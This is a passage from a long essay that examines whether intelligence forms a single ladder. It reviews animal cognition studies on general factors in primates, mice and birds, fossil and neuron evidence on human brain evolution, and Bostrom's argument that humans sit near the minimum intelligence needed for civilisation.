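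These experiments are much weaker evidence about what people could learn, because they tested whether one skill improves another, not whether there are skills that people cannot acquire. SF had an ordinary memory for letters, but he had spent his 250 hours on digits, and he might have done as well with letters if he had found a code for them.

Studies of experts partly answer the question of whether people learn medicine, plumbing and chess by the same mechanisms. Chase and Ericsson reported in a 1982 review that experts in chess, bridge, electronics and programming all remember meaningful material from their field much better than novices do, apparently because they recognise patterns and know how these fit together. People seem to learn these patterns by the same process across fields, even though the patterns themselves are specific to each field. This evidence is not conclusive, because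 different mechanisms could produce similar-looking knowledge.

If skills rarely transfer, the main limit on a person's breadth may be time. Gobet and Simon repeat an earlier estimate that a high level of expertise takes about 10,000 hours. At four hours a day that is almost seven years, so someone with fifty years to practice could master about seven unrelated fields, and the estimate doesn't restrict which ones.

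## Comparing humans with other animals

Experts and novices are all human, but the line in Yudkowsky's diagram begins with a mouse and a chimpanzee. People ranked animals this way long before psychology existed. *Categorizing Ideas about Trees* explains that European naturalists arranged living things in a single series, called the ladder of nature or scale of beings, usually with humans at the top. The sixteenth-century Chinese naturalist Li Shizhen went from insects through fish, reptiles, birds and beasts to humans, an order he described as proceeding "from humble to noble", according to *Before Linnaeus and Darwin*.

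The zoologist Peter Simon Pallas rejected the ladder in 1766 and described the living world as a tree instead. Darwin's theory of common descent later turned this into a family tree with no fixed top. Psychologists were slower to give up the ladder. *The origin of the phrase comparative psychology* quotes an 1869 address in which John William Jackson told the Psychological Association of Glasgow that the subject must embrace "the entire animate scale". A century later, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell asked why comparative psychology still had no theory. *It's just evolution* (Brodbeck and Brodbeck, 2015) reports that later critics made the same complaint. Hodos and Campbell blamed the ladder, saying that researchers were comparing fish, rats and monkeys as if these were successive stages in the evolution of the human mind. But living species are the tips of a branching tree, so none is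 a lower stage of another.

The mouse in Yudkowsky's diagram is not a stage on the way to the chimpanzee. Their lineages separated tens of millions of years ago, and both have been evolving ever since. Chimpanzees and humans separated much later, so a mouse is equally distantly related to both. Ancestry therefore cannot justify the spacing in the diagram. It also weakens Bostrom's train metaphor, because evolution never turned a mouse into a chimpanzee.

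The tree doesn't rule out ranking living species on a trait, as the running speed example showed, but the ranking has to be based on measurements of the animals themselves.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed such measurements and concluded that they showed no differences in intelligence, of kind or of degree, among non-human vertebrates. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021), he also held that animals behave intelligently mainly by learning associations, and that humans differ from them because only humans have a specialised mechanism for language. If Macphail was right, goldfish, mice and chimpanzees all belong at one point on the line. Humans would be above that point because they crossed a natural threshold, so their position would not be arbitrary.

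Macphail knew that some species do better than others on particular tests, but he attributed this to what he called contextual variables, such as appetite, eyesight or the ability to handle the apparatus. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, describe how easily such variables can mislead. Female marmosets and tamarins solve more problems than males, but they are also keener on food, while the males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers accounted for attention to the test, the males did just as well. The design of a test can matter too. If there are only two places to look for food, a monkey that chooses at random is right half the time, and many monkeys seem content with that. When there are more places, they try harder to remember.

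Most of Macphail's colleagues disliked his hypothesis. One commentary, quoted in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, called it "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Other colleagues produced counterexamples. According to *Arthropod Intelligence?*, monkeys, unlike pigeons, learn to sort pictures faster when a single feature determines the answer, presumably because they can attend to that feature alone. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that species do differ and that some animals do more than learn associations. Thomas Zentall, who is more sympathetic to Macphail, concedes in *Macphail (1987) Revisited* that it may be impossible to prove him wrong, because nobody can be certain that a test suits every species tested.

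An animal may fail a task because of a contextual variable, such as poor eyesight, rather than limited intelligence. A hypothesis that can explain away any result like this is not very useful, but the explanation becomes less plausible when a species fails many different tasks, because it is much harder to find a contextual variable that would affect them all. The explanation is also less plausible for some tasks than for others. In reversal learning, an animal first learns which of two objects hides food, and then the experimenter moves the food to the other one. The animal has already mastered the first rule when the critical part starts, so its score should depend less on how well it sees or how hungry it is.

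### Differences between primate species

In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled laboratory results for 24 groups of non-human primates from nine types of experiment, including detours around obstacles, tool use and reversal learning. They looked for a single ranking of the groups that would fit all the results. Their best ranking correctly predicted which of two groups did better in 85 per cent of comparisons, and it put the great apes above all the others. Reversal learning had the strongest association with the ranking. In 2007 they reported that a group's position depended more on its overall brain size than on brain size relative to the body.

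Simon Reader and colleagues reached a similar result in 2011 without using test scores. For 62 primate species, they collected published reports of animals inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. A single component accounted for 65 per cent of the variance in these five measures. Species that scored highly on it also tended to rank highly in Deaner's analysis.

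In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues compared species on two tests of self-control. In one, food lay inside a transparent tube, and the animal had to go to an open end instead of grabbing at the food through the wall. In the other, the experimenter repeatedly hid food in one place and then, in full view, put it somewhere else. Primates with larger brains did better. Burkart and colleagues compared the scores with Deaner's ranking for the 11 species or groups that appeared in both. After allowing for the tendency of related species to resemble one another, they found that the ranking accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the scores.

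Macphail's hypothesis looks wrong for primates. Nimble hands might help an ape use tools, but they would hardly help it resist grabbing at a transparent tube. The results also support a limited version of the order claim, since a single ranking fits most of the comparisons among these species.

They depend on comparing species that are far apart. Burkart and colleagues point out that a set running from lemurs and their relatives to great apes will yield a larger general factor than a set of close relatives. In 2012, Federica Amici and colleagues found no general factor across 17 tasks taken by 99 individuals of seven species. Burkart and colleagues suggest that none appeared because individual scores are noisy and the seven species are too similar in intelligence. The first explanation is reasonable, but the second is less convincing because the seven included both great apes and monkeys,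 which Deaner's ranking had separated. These analyses also left out humans, so they do not show where humans would be on the same scale.

### Differences within a species

The factor that separates species is not necessarily the one that separates individuals, as the comparison of people and giraffes showed. Burkart and colleagues therefore use G for a general factor found by comparing species, and g for one found by comparing individuals of the same species.

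Mice provide the best evidence for g in animals. Researchers typically give them five learning tasks, such as finding the way through a maze, telling smells apart and remembering what led to a shock. The first component usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in their scores. Mice that score highly on it also tend to be good at ignoring distractions and, in one experiment with 26 animals, at two harder tests of reasoning. In another experiment, 43 mice took 21 further tests of traits such as running speed, balance and fear, and most of these had little relation to g. In an experiment with only 29 mice, training their working memory raised their g, unlike the training programmes for people.

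The results for other species are weaker. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins. All the tasks loaded positively on a general factor, but the loadings were small, from 0.25 to 0.54. The factor predicted which of two monkeys did better on a task 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for Deaner's comparisons between groups of primates. Banerjee and colleagues take this as a sign that general ability varies much more between species than between individual tamarins, assuming that the two factors are similar and the tests equally noisy.

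Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, tested 22 pigeons on learning, memory, flexibility and reaction time. Some of the correlations were negative, so there was no positive manifold. The measures all loaded positively on the first component only after Flaim and Blaisdell left out reaction time, which may have measured how fast a bird moves more than how fast it thinks. They had this reason to doubt the task before they saw the results, but the evidence for a general factor is weaker when it depends on which tasks are included.

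The choice of tasks can determine whether a study finds a general factor of intelligence in animals. van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, raised pheasant chicks under identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tasks. They found no significant general factor. They then tried all 84 ways of choosing six of the nine tasks, and 14 of these produced a significant factor that accounted for 28 to 35 per cent of the variance. A researcher who had used only one of those 14 combinations could have concluded that pheasants have general intelligence.

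Results for dogs and chimpanzees are also mixed. Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams reported a g factor in 68 border collies in 2016, but it accounted for only 17 per cent of the variance. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, object that the battery really contained only three tasks, one of them unreliable. Esther Herrmann and colleagues found no g in 106 chimpanzees, but they also found none in 105 young children who took the same tests. William Hopkins and colleagues gave most of those tests to 99 other chimpanzees in 2014 and did find a g factor, which was stable when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

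### How large the correlations are

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues collected 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in non-human animals. The average correlation was 0.185, which they regard as weak support for general intelligence.

This seems to conflict with the reports on mice, in which the first component accounts for about as much of the variance as the human g factor often does. But the share depends on the number of tasks. Even with five unrelated tasks, the first component would account for 20 per cent of the variance, because each task contributes a fifth of the total. Rearranging the formula from the hand calculation of g gives the highest average correlation compatible with a given share.

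| Who was compared | Number of measures | Share of first component | Average correlation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | 5 | 38% | 0.23 |
| 22 pigeons, without reaction time | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| 62 primate species | 5 | 65% | 0.56 |
| People, with a typical share of 40 to 60% | 15 | 40–60% | 0.36–0.57 |

If five tasks all correlate at Poirier's average of 0.185, the first component accounts for 35 per cent of the variance, which is in the usual range for mice. With fifteen tasks, it would account for 24 per cent. Poirier's result is therefore compatible with the positive reports, but those reports make animals look more like people than they are. The tamarins' loadings imply an average correlation of only about 0.12.

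Poor measurement could be part of the reason. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out that nobody knows whether low correlations in such studies mean that the tasks draw on different processes or that the tests are imprecise. If each test correlates at only 0.5 with a repetition of itself, two abilities with a true correlation of 0.37 would appear to correlate at 0.185. People can sit through hours of carefully designed questions, whereas a tamarin may get only one try at a task and may not pay attention to it. Animals may therefore have a stronger g than the average suggests, but confirming this would require better tests.

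Even in species that have g, evolution does not always favour more of it. In *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022) tested 38 wild pied babblers in the Kalahari on three tasks and found that the birds with lower general scores raised more fledglings per year. The study cannot show that cleverness caused birds to raise fewer fledglings, but it is a reminder that brains have drawbacks and that evolution was not pushing every species towards higher general intelligence.

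### A pattern or an ability

Burkart and colleagues argue that the general factors reflect a real ability to reason and behave flexibly. They mainly dispute the view that an animal's mind is only a collection of modules, which are domain-specific mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems. If that were so, each species should have the modules its way of life requires, and a species that was good at one task would not regularly be good at the others. Modules also need little brain tissue, so their number would not obviously depend on brain size. Yet G is stable across very different kinds of data and correlates with both brain size and self-control.

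Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reply in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". They accuse Burkart and colleagues of confusing how mental processes work with how scores vary. Thomson made the same point about human tests. A larger brain could improve many separate mechanisms at once, and a species with one would then do better at everything without having any general mechanism. Banerjee and colleagues, who believe they found g in tamarins, make the same distinction. They say some basic property of nerve tissue could make individuals better or worse at everything even if their minds consisted entirely of modules.

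Shuker and colleagues seem right about what a factor can prove. Burkart and colleagues partly agree, saying that a factor needs independent confirmation and that researchers have barely begun to provide it for individual differences in primates. The experiments on attention and working memory in mice are the right kind of evidence because they connect g to particular mental processes.

The objection weakens the order claim less than the generality claim. If chimpanzees outperform lemurs on nearly every task, they rank above lemurs, whether the cause is one general ability or small advantages in many separate ones. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the further assumption that intelligence varies continuously, as one quantity, across the whole tree of life. The primate data do not establish that, because they provide no way to compare a monkey with an octopus.

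### Uneven profiles

In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between humans and apes, giving 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing a tool that would work. The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on these, and better than the orangutans. The other tasks were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone, following a pointing finger or working out what a person was trying to do. The children did better on these than both species of ape.

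If toddlers were just further along a single scale than chimpanzees, they should have been ahead on the physical tasks as well as the social ones. They may have had an unfair advantage on the social tasks because the experimenters were human. A chimpanzee might follow another chimpanzee's intentions better than a person's, and Macphail worried about this sort of contextual variable. The result for physical tasks is harder to explain away. It suggests that human adults' enormous lead in dealing with the physical world develops mostly after age two and a half.

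Birds that store food have uneven abilities of a different kind. Because they have to find what they hid, some have evolved an exceptional memory for places, as Kelly's squirrel apparently did. Burkart and colleagues note that such abilities typically do not extend to problems they did not evolve to solve. A bird could therefore be better than most mammals at finding hidden seeds but much worse at almost everything else.

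The most famous case of an animal beating people at a mental task is a chimpanzee called Ayumu. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa had taught him to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In an experiment they published in 2007, five numerals appeared and then turned into blank squares, and he had to touch the squares in the right order from memory. When the numerals were visible for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu was right about 80 per cent of the time, and university students about 40 per cent.

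But Ayumu had practised for a long time, and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice on the task, and both reached Ayumu's level. The runner SF had already shown how much practice can improve an ordinary memory when he learned to repeat 80 digits. Ayumu's performance is still remarkable for a chimpanzee, and he may have needed less practice than people do, but the two people who matched him are enough to show that humans can do the task as well as he can.

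### How close humans come to dominance

Humans do not strictly dominate other species, because that would require matching or beating them at every task. A dog can follow a scent trail that no person can detect, and nobody has shown that a person could find thousands of hidden seeds as well as the best food-storing birds. Following a scent depends more on the senses than on thinking, but finding hidden seeds seems to test cognition. A person with a notebook would probably beat the birds, so the comparison depends on whether the task is defined to allow one.

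Human adults do at least as well as other primates on nearly all the kinds of task that psychologists give to those primates. They can remember where food went, reverse a rule, choose a tool and learn by watching, and the chimpanzee Ayumu's apparent win over people disappeared once people practised the task. People can also learn nearly everything in a chimpanzee's test battery, whereas no chimpanzee has learned algebra or anything close to it. Ranking adult humans above chimpanzees therefore requires only the very weak assumption that a few specialised skills should not be given great weight.

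The choice of tasks favours people to some extent. Humans design the tests, so the tests leave out any ability that no psychologist has thought of. Human adults can also ask what the experimenter wants, while an ape has to work it out from the rewards. These advantages could hide more exceptions, but they are unlikely to account for the whole difference between the two species.

The tests are much less useful for measuring the size of that difference. Most adults, like a great physicist, would get almost everything right on the battery that Herrmann and colleagues used, so their scores would not show how far their abilities exceed what the test requires. Comparing the gap between a chimpanzee and an ordinary adult with the gap between that adult and Einstein would require tasks on which the chimpanzee scores above zero and Einstein still makes mistakes. Even then, the answer would depend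 on how the scores were scaled.

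## How humans reached their present level

Comparing living species can show that humans rank above chimpanzees, but not why human ability stopped rising where it did. Nick Bostrom's explanation, quoted on organism.earth, is that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were especially well adapted to it.

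### Bostrom's minimum-level argument

The argument has three premises. The first is that our ancestors' intelligence rose gradually, so they passed through every level between an ape's and ours. The second is that a lineage starts a civilisation soon after it becomes clever enough. The third is that civilisation develops much faster than brains evolve. If all three are true, our ancestors had only just become clever enough when civilisation began, and selection has had almost no time since then to raise our intelligence further.

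Technically Exists (2018), a personal blog, estimates that evolution took about 50 million years to get from the brains of ratlike animals to those of chimpanzees (strictly, of the ancestor we share with them), and about 5 million more to get to human brains. It argues that such a slow process was unlikely to end exactly when civilisation started. A species that has only just become intelligent enough to start a civilisation will be close to the minimum intelligence required, however much higher intelligence can go.

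The last premise is the safest. Our ancestors' brains grew from about 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres in roughly 2.5 million years. At that average rate, they would have grown by about 4 cubic centimetres, or 0.3%, in the 12,000 years since farming began. Brain size varies far more than that among healthy adults today.

### Brains in the fossil record

Fossil skulls support the premise of a gradual rise, at least for brain size. The dates and volumes here are approximate.

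| Group | When it lived (years ago) | Typical brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–2.9 million | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.5 million | 600 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million–100,000 | 950 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 | 1,400 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000–present | 1,350 |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000–236,000 | 500 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–60,000 | 420 |

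According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, brain size changed little while upright posture was developing, 4 to 6 million years ago. The great expansion began with the ice ages, 2.5 million years ago. Temperature and rainfall sometimes fell so sharply that whole forests disappeared within decades, which harmed animals that depended on fruit more than those that could eat other things. If such crises favoured larger brains, human intelligence is partly a result of abrupt climate change. But the evidence for the crises comes from Greenland ice cores, which reach back only about 120,000 years.

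The last two rows of the table show that brains did not grow in every lineage. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, lived at the same time as people with brains more than twice as large. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, where archaeologists have found its stone tools. Some researchers think it descended from *Homo erectus*, in which case its brain shrank by about half. Others think it descended from an earlier, smaller-brained ancestor.

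Brain volume is only a rough guide to the number of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues devised a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. In 2009 they reported that four men's brains contained an average of 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. Larger rodents tend to have larger neurons, so a rodent with a brain as heavy as ours would have only about 12 billion. In primates, the number of neurons grows roughly in proportion to brain weight, and humans have about as many as expected for a primate brain as heavy as ours. Herculano-Houzel therefore describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain.

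Her finding fits a gradual rise well because it suggests that human brains continued an old trend. Neuron counts are less helpful for comparing how intelligent different species are. People have roughly three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, but that doesn't mean they are three times as intelligent. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, mostly in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. People have far more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but a 2014 study estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion there, more than twice as many as a person.

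Human brains may have become smaller recently. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 skulls and concluded that average brain size fell about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people needed smaller brains once they could rely on knowledge held by others, and compared human societies with ant colonies. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski replied in 2022 that most of the skulls were very recent and that few came from the time of the supposed decrease. They found no decrease over the last 30,000 years. DeSilva's team answered in 2023 that brains have shrunk, but that when and why remain open questions. A decrease in size would not necessarily mean that people became less intelligent, since a smaller brain can be better organised.

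### Whether people had to become cleverer before they could farm

The weakest premise is that civilisation began soon after people became clever enough. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but has farmed for only the last 12,000.

The essay *How minimal is our intelligence?* argues that the delay had more to do with climate and crops than with brains. A city needs food it can store through years of famine, and grain keeps much better than fruit such as bananas. The Fertile Crescent, in the Middle East, had an unusual variety of wild grains because three land masses meet there, and its long dry season suited them. The climate became stable only when the last glacial period ended, about 12,000 years ago. Storage techniques also took time to develop. People were storing grain in crude stone-lined pits by 9500 BCE, and by about 6000 BCE they had buildings that could keep 80 tons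 of wheat in good condition for four years.

The obvious objection is that an earlier warm period, between about 130,000 and 110,000 years ago, lasted longer than the present one has so far, yet there is no sign that anyone farmed during it. The essay answers that people then depended on fish for a fatty acid that the brain needs, and could not spread to the Fertile Crescent until a genetic change about 80,000 years ago allowed them to make it from other foods. This seems doubtful, because fossils from the Skhul and Qafzeh caves show that *Homo sapiens* was living in what is now Israel around 100,000 years ago. People may have been too few to develop farming, may have had too little technique to build on, or may not yet have been clever enough.

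There is better evidence that the ability to farm is at least a few tens of thousands of years old. People in the Middle East, China, Mexico and several other regions took up farming independently, within several thousand years of one another. The ancestors of the first Mexican farmers had separated from those of the first Middle Eastern farmers at least 30,000 years earlier. Both groups are much more likely to have inherited the necessary intelligence from common ancestors than to have evolved it separately as the last ice age ended.

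This damages Bostrom's argument less than it may seem to, because 30,000 years is only about 1 per cent of the time in which human brains expanded. Even 300,000 years of growth at the average rate would add only about 8 per cent to brain volume. People could therefore be somewhat above the minimum, but probably not far above it, unless something unusual happened to their minds in that time.

The minimum also depends on circumstances. A cleverer species might have farmed in a harsher climate or with worse crops, and a less clever one might have done so with better crops. Bostrom's claim has to be about the minimum for the conditions our ancestors faced.

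### What a larger brain would have cost

Selection may have stopped raising human intelligence long before farming began, because the disadvantages of being more intelligent had come to match the benefits. Bostrom's argument suggests instead that intelligence would have kept rising with more time for selection.

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 25 per cent of its glucose, according to *How minimal is our intelligence?* Weight for weight, it uses about 16 times as much as the rest of the body. The burden is greater in childhood. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain takes more than 40 per cent of a child's daily energy at around the age of five. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add that cleverer animals often mature more slowly. A long childhood spent learning brings little benefit where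 predators or disease will probably kill the learner early.

Birth also limits brain size, since a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Human babies are born with brains less than a third of their adult size, and someone has to feed and protect them while the rest grows. In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued that babies are born when they are because their mothers cannot supply any more energy, and that the pelvis matters less than people had assumed. Under either explanation, a larger brain would have put more strain on the mother.

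Hills and Hertwig (2011), in *Why aren't we smarter already*, propose that better cognition also has mental drawbacks. They criticise the "more-is-better" view of cognition behind enthusiasm for drugs that improve memory or attention. Simple molecular changes, such as extra NMDA receptors (proteins that help nerve cells strengthen their connections), can improve memory. They ask why such changes have not already evolved if better memory is always an advantage.

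*Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, argues that too much of a mental ability can be harmful. Someone who cannot stop remembering a terrible event would be better off with a worse memory. Stimulants mainly help people with poor attention, and can make others perform worse. The summary compares intelligence with height. Being eight feet tall might be nice, but most hearts could not pump blood that high.

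This is an alternative to Bostrom's account. If foragers had reached the best balance of benefits and drawbacks 200,000 years ago, they could have stayed at that level until the climate allowed farming, and the level need not have been close to the minimum. Skulls provide some support for both views. Brain volume has been fairly steady since the first *Homo sapiens*, which suggests that they had already reached such a balance. But Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that braincases continued to become rounder and reached their present shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so brains may have kept changing in ways that volume does not capture.

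Even if evolution had perfectly balanced the benefits and drawbacks of intelligence for foragers, that balance would be a poor guide to how intelligent people could be today. A brain that needed an extra hundred calories a day might have killed a forager in a bad year, but most people now could easily get them.

Genetics gives another reason to expect room above the present human level. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of part of *Superintelligence*, describes a proposal to "spell-check" genomes by removing the harmful mutations that everyone carries. If many of these mutations slightly reduce intelligence, nobody alive is as intelligent as even the existing human design allows. *How minimal is our intelligence?* gives the usual counterargument that a gene variant that raised intelligence without drawbacks would already have spread to everyone. This argument holds for variants with large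 effects, but selection barely acts on those with tiny effects, so thousands of harmful ones could persist.

### Limits on brains and limits on thinking

Most of these constraints would not apply to a mind without a body like ours. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* examines whether evolution has brought neurons close to a physical limit on processing information, and the essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* describes several reasons to think it may have. Smaller neurons can sit closer together and exchange signals sooner, but those in the human cortex are already near the size at which random openings of their ion channels, the pores that produce nerve signals, would cause too many misfirings. A larger brain would avoid this problem, but its signals would have to travel further.

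These limits apply to neurons. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, and light in a glass fibre travels about two million times faster. Electronic systems also have to get rid of heat, but the birth canal doesn't limit their size, and they don't depend on the energy a forager can gather. *Plenty of room above us* adds that people can barely inspect or edit how they think. The method of loci, in which people remember items by imagining them along a route, is a rare and limited exception.

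No thinking system can compute the uncomputable or learn every possible pattern equally well. *There are no free lunches* reports the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's suggestion that people might already be close to such a limit. He compares mental abilities to sliders, where raising one mostly lowers others, so improving attention might damage memory. The essay responds that people who are better at one of these abilities tend to be better at the others too.

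That reply is inadequate, because positive correlations across people are compatible with trade-offs inside every brain. Similarly, families who spend more on housing usually also spend more on cars, because some families are richer, yet each family still has to choose how to divide its money. More importantly, Hoel's trade-offs, like Kelly's, hold only for a given amount of resources, and there is no evidence that the brain has the most resources possible.

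The title of Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* claims that human intelligence is the maximum. The essay observes that people are far more intelligent, and cooperate in far larger groups, than evolution would lead one to expect. Exceeding that expectation is not evidence of having reached a maximum. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the evolution of human ancestors as evidence about how much ability each further investment in thinking adds. He wants people who disagree about these returns to state the curves they assume, so that they can be tested against history. Returns could fall steeply just above the human level, but anyone who proposes this should explain why they would fall there.

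### What our own existence can show

The fact that human intelligence evolved on Earth does not seem to show that it was easy to evolve, though people sometimes argue that it does. Shulman and Bostrom explain why by comparing two hypothetical universes. In one, nearly every planet with life eventually produces human-level minds, while in the other only one in 10^1000 does. In either universe, everyone who asks how hard intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved, so we cannot seem to infer from our own existence which kind of universe we are in.

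Philosophers disagree about how to make this reasoning precise. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a fair coin determines whether God creates ten people or a thousand, each in a numbered room. You are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. You would be certain to be in one of those rooms if there were ten people, but would have only a 1 per cent chance if there were a thousand. The odds are therefore 100 to 1 that only ten people exist.

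The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist. That makes a thousand people 100 times as likely before you see your room number, which cancels out the effect of seeing the number. Applied to evolution, this assumption makes our existence overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, since there would be far more observers like us if it did. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. On the self-sampling assumption, we have to look for facts that observers would not be guaranteed to find.

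### Clever animals and a single technological lineage

Intelligence has evolved in several lineages outside our own ancestry. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows and ravens, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Some researchers compare the intelligence of elephants with that of the great apes. This convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits, suggests that it is not extremely hard for complex learning to evolve from a simple nervous system.

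This evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and that ancestor might have had some rare feature that made later intelligence possible. A crow's way of solving problems might also be impossible to extend to human level, just as improving a chess program cannot produce general intelligence.

Only one lineage has started a technological civilisation. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would be true even if the last stage were fairly easy, because the first species to reach it occupies the niche and drives competitors to extinction. Neanderthals may have been such a competitor. Their brains kept evolving to be larger after their lineage split from ours, and they disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread into their territory.

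But pre-emption cannot explain why no species reached our level earlier. Dolphins and their relatives had large brains millions of years before our ancestors did, but they had no hands and could not make fire. Octopuses have capable arms, but most live alone and die within a few years, so the young cannot learn from their parents. It seems that a large brain is not enough by itself, and that our ancestors were also lucky to have hands, social lives and long lifespans.

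Timing is another clue. A "hard step" is an evolutionary change so unlikely that, on average, it would take longer than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to having one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, when we hear only about the successful attempts. In those attempts, even a lock that would take a million years on average opened within the hour, so we can learn almost nothing about its difficulty from the time it took. We can learn more from the time left over, because when there are many hard locks, the last one usually opens near the end of the hour.

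Earth has probably used about four fifths of its habitable time. If evolution needed n hard steps and completed them all within the habitable time, the chance that it finished this early is 0.8^n, which is 21 per cent for seven steps and about 1 per cent for twenty. The model also spreads hard steps across the planet's whole history. If the last of seven happened recently, the chance that any of the others happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is under 1 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was at most one hard step in that period. This makes a long series of lucky breakthroughs unlikely, but a single one is still possible.

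### A threshold just below the human level

In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three ways to interpret the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. There may have been such a step between apes and humans, human intelligence may evolve relatively easily, or our common ancestor with these animals may have had an unusually extensible brain. A single step would be the best reason to deny that the human level is arbitrary, even if evolution could have stopped before reaching it.

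The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick defend a version of this view in their 2016 book *Why Only Us*. They argue that language depends on one mental operation, which combines two elements into a unit that can be combined with others. This lets people place one thought inside another without limit, as in "she thinks that he knows that I lied". They think a small genetic change could have produced this operation. There is no halfway point between a fixed limit on such nesting and no limit in principle, although memory limits how much nesting anyone can follow.

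Another candidate is the ability to copy culture reliably. Suppose each generation retains 95 per cent of what the previous one knew and makes discoveries worth another 4 per cent. Knowledge then shrinks by 1 per cent a generation, until all that remains is what individuals can work out for themselves. If the discoveries are worth 6 per cent instead, knowledge grows by 1 per cent a generation and is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 generations. A small, gradual improvement in memory or teaching would be enough to take a species across this threshold.

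Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts are evidence against a large new brain structure, but neither proposal requires one. The copying model also helps explain the long delay before farming, because knowledge grows very slowly just above the threshold. If it grew by 0.05 per cent a generation, it would take about 35,000 years to double.

Bostrom's minimum level is a threshold, so he can agree with Chomsky and Berwick that humans are just above one and got there by a contingent route. They may still disagree about how far other minds could surpass ours. If the threshold is only the point where culture starts to accumulate, a mind with a better memory and more inventiveness could be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. If crossing it made people universal explainers in Deutsch's sense, other minds could surpass us only in speed and memory.

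## What hunter-gatherer life shaped the mind to do

For almost all of the 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, everyone lived by hunting and gathering. No forager needed algebra, yet people with much the same brains can learn it at school. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, found this so strange that he stopped believing natural selection could explain the human mind.

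### Wallace's puzzle

In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Wallace assumed that natural selection gives a species only what helps it at the time, not what a later way of life will require. From skull measurements, he estimated that if an ape's brain size is set at 10, the peoples he called savages score 26 and Europeans 32. But he thought those peoples' lives required hardly more thought than wolves need to hunt in a pack or foxes need to bury food for later, so a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for them. He inferred that some mind had prepared the human brain in advance, much as a breeder works towards an improved plant.

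Much of this was prejudice. Wallace ranked the races, and he took a lack of words for large numbers as a lack of intellect. But he was right that the people he looked down on had brains capable of far more than their lives required, if someone taught them. Foragers' children can learn mathematics at school as other children do.

He also assumed that prehistoric people had lived like the foragers of his own day, but with less thought. But living foragers have been evolving for as long as everyone else. Many trade with farmers and use metal tools, many live on land farmers did not want, and they differ greatly from one another. They are good evidence of what it takes to live without farming, but they can't show how anyone lived 100,000 years ago.

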